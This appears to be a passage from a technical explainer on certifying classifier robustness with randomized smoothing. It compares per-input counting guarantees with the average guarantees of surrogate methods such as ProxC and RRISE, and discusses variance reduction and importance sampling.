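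The certification step takes one forward pass instead of 1,950. Finding the label still takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51, a 39-fold reduction. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested the method on news articles, with an attacker who inserts words or word fragments. The method approved 71% of articles for one insertion and 4.5% for five, while the full certificate approved 89% and 15%.

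### Guarantees for each input and guarantees on average

Counting guarantees that, for any fixed input, the bound is too high in at most a fraction α of repeated runs. The only source of error is the random noise draws, so counting again with fresh noise gives another independent chance of a correct bound.

The guarantees in *RRISE* and for ProxC hold on average over inputs, so a method with an allowed failure rate of 5% can be wrong about the same 5% of inputs every time. If 5% of a car's camera images come from night driving, the method could fail on all of them and still satisfy the guarantee. In *RRISE*, running the calculation again would not help, because the second network always gives the same prediction for the same image. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk for a rare class can exceed the stated rate.

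The average also includes inputs that the method rejects. ProxC's 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all inputs, so if it approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approvals could be false. In *RRISE*, with a permitted failure rate of 25%, if three quarters of the images received a certificate, a third of the certificates could overstate the radius. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so the failure rate for any one set can exceed the limit. ProxC's measured rate was 5.8% for a vision transformer at a radius of zero.

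Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need a full certificate. An average guarantee also suits a statement about a whole test set. It is less suitable for finding individual fragile images, because the errors may concentrate on those images.

### Using a surrogate to help a count

A surrogate can also save computation without providing a guarantee. The simplest way is to use it to choose the inputs on which to count the classifier's predictions under noise. One could compute the single-point estimate for 10,000 images, then take 10,000 fresh noise draws for each of the 1,000 images with the lowest estimates. Every Clopper–Pearson bound would be valid because the images were chosen before the draws began. This selection would miss fragile images with high estimates, but running the same count on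 a random sample of the other 9,000 would show roughly how many.

Zargarbashi and colleagues test a related scheme in which ProxC approves some inputs and the full certificate is run on the rest. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, this scheme approved 72.35% of images, compared with 70.06% for the full certificate alone. The extra 2.29 points are exactly ProxC's false approvals, not a gain in robustness. Zargarbashi and colleagues report an average of 829 forward passes per image instead of 2,000, a 2.4-fold reduction, though ProxC's stated approval rate would imply about 907. The scheme keeps only the average guarantee, because ProxC's approvals are final. Using the surrogate only to choose which inputs to count would keep the guarantee for each counted input.

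The surrogate can also reduce the random error of a count. The linear model's own robustness, Φ(z), is known exactly, so the noise draws are needed only to estimate how the network's robustness differs from it. Each draw counts as +1 if only the network keeps the label, −1 if only the linear model does, and 0 otherwise. Φ(z) plus the average of these values is an unbiased estimate of p(x), however poor the surrogate is, provided that its offset and weights were fixed before the draws.

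The number of draws saved depends on how often the network and the averaged surrogate disagree. For the margin 1 + ε₁ − 0.01‖ε‖² in 100 dimensions at σ = 1, they disagree on about 4.5% of draws. The variance per draw is then 0.045 instead of 0.25, so the same precision takes less than a fifth as many draws. If they disagree on a large share of draws, the correction can be noisier than a plain count.

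This approach can also give a guaranteed lower bound. The true robustness is at least Φ(z) minus the probability that the linear model keeps the label and the network does not, and a Clopper–Pearson bound can give an upper limit on that probability. Suppose Φ(z) is 0.841 and this disagreement occurs on 10 of 1,000 draws. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound is 0.82, while a plain count of 841 out of 1,000 gives 0.80.

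The gain disappears for the most robust inputs. If 1,000 draws show no disagreement, the probability of disagreement could still be 0.7%, the same uncertainty that a plain count leaves when every draw keeps the label. Certifying a large radius therefore still requires very many draws, even with a surrogate used this way.

A gradient can save far more draws when estimating rare failures. Importance sampling shifts the centre of the noise towards the boundary, so that failures become common, and then weights each failure to correct for the shift. If a flat boundary lies 4σ away, a plain count needs over 3 million draws to estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%. If the noise is shifted 4σ towards the boundary along the surrogate's weight vector, half the draws fail and about 450 draws are enough.

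The estimate is unbiased whichever direction the noise is shifted, but a small sample can mislead. If a second boundary lies equally far away on the opposite side, almost none of the shifted draws will reach it, and the estimate will usually be about half the true failure rate, with a small apparent error. Drawing half of the noise from the original distribution caps every weight at 2, which makes a valid bound possible again. However, that bound has to allow for failures the surrogate did not predict, and ruling those out takes about as many ordinary draws as before.
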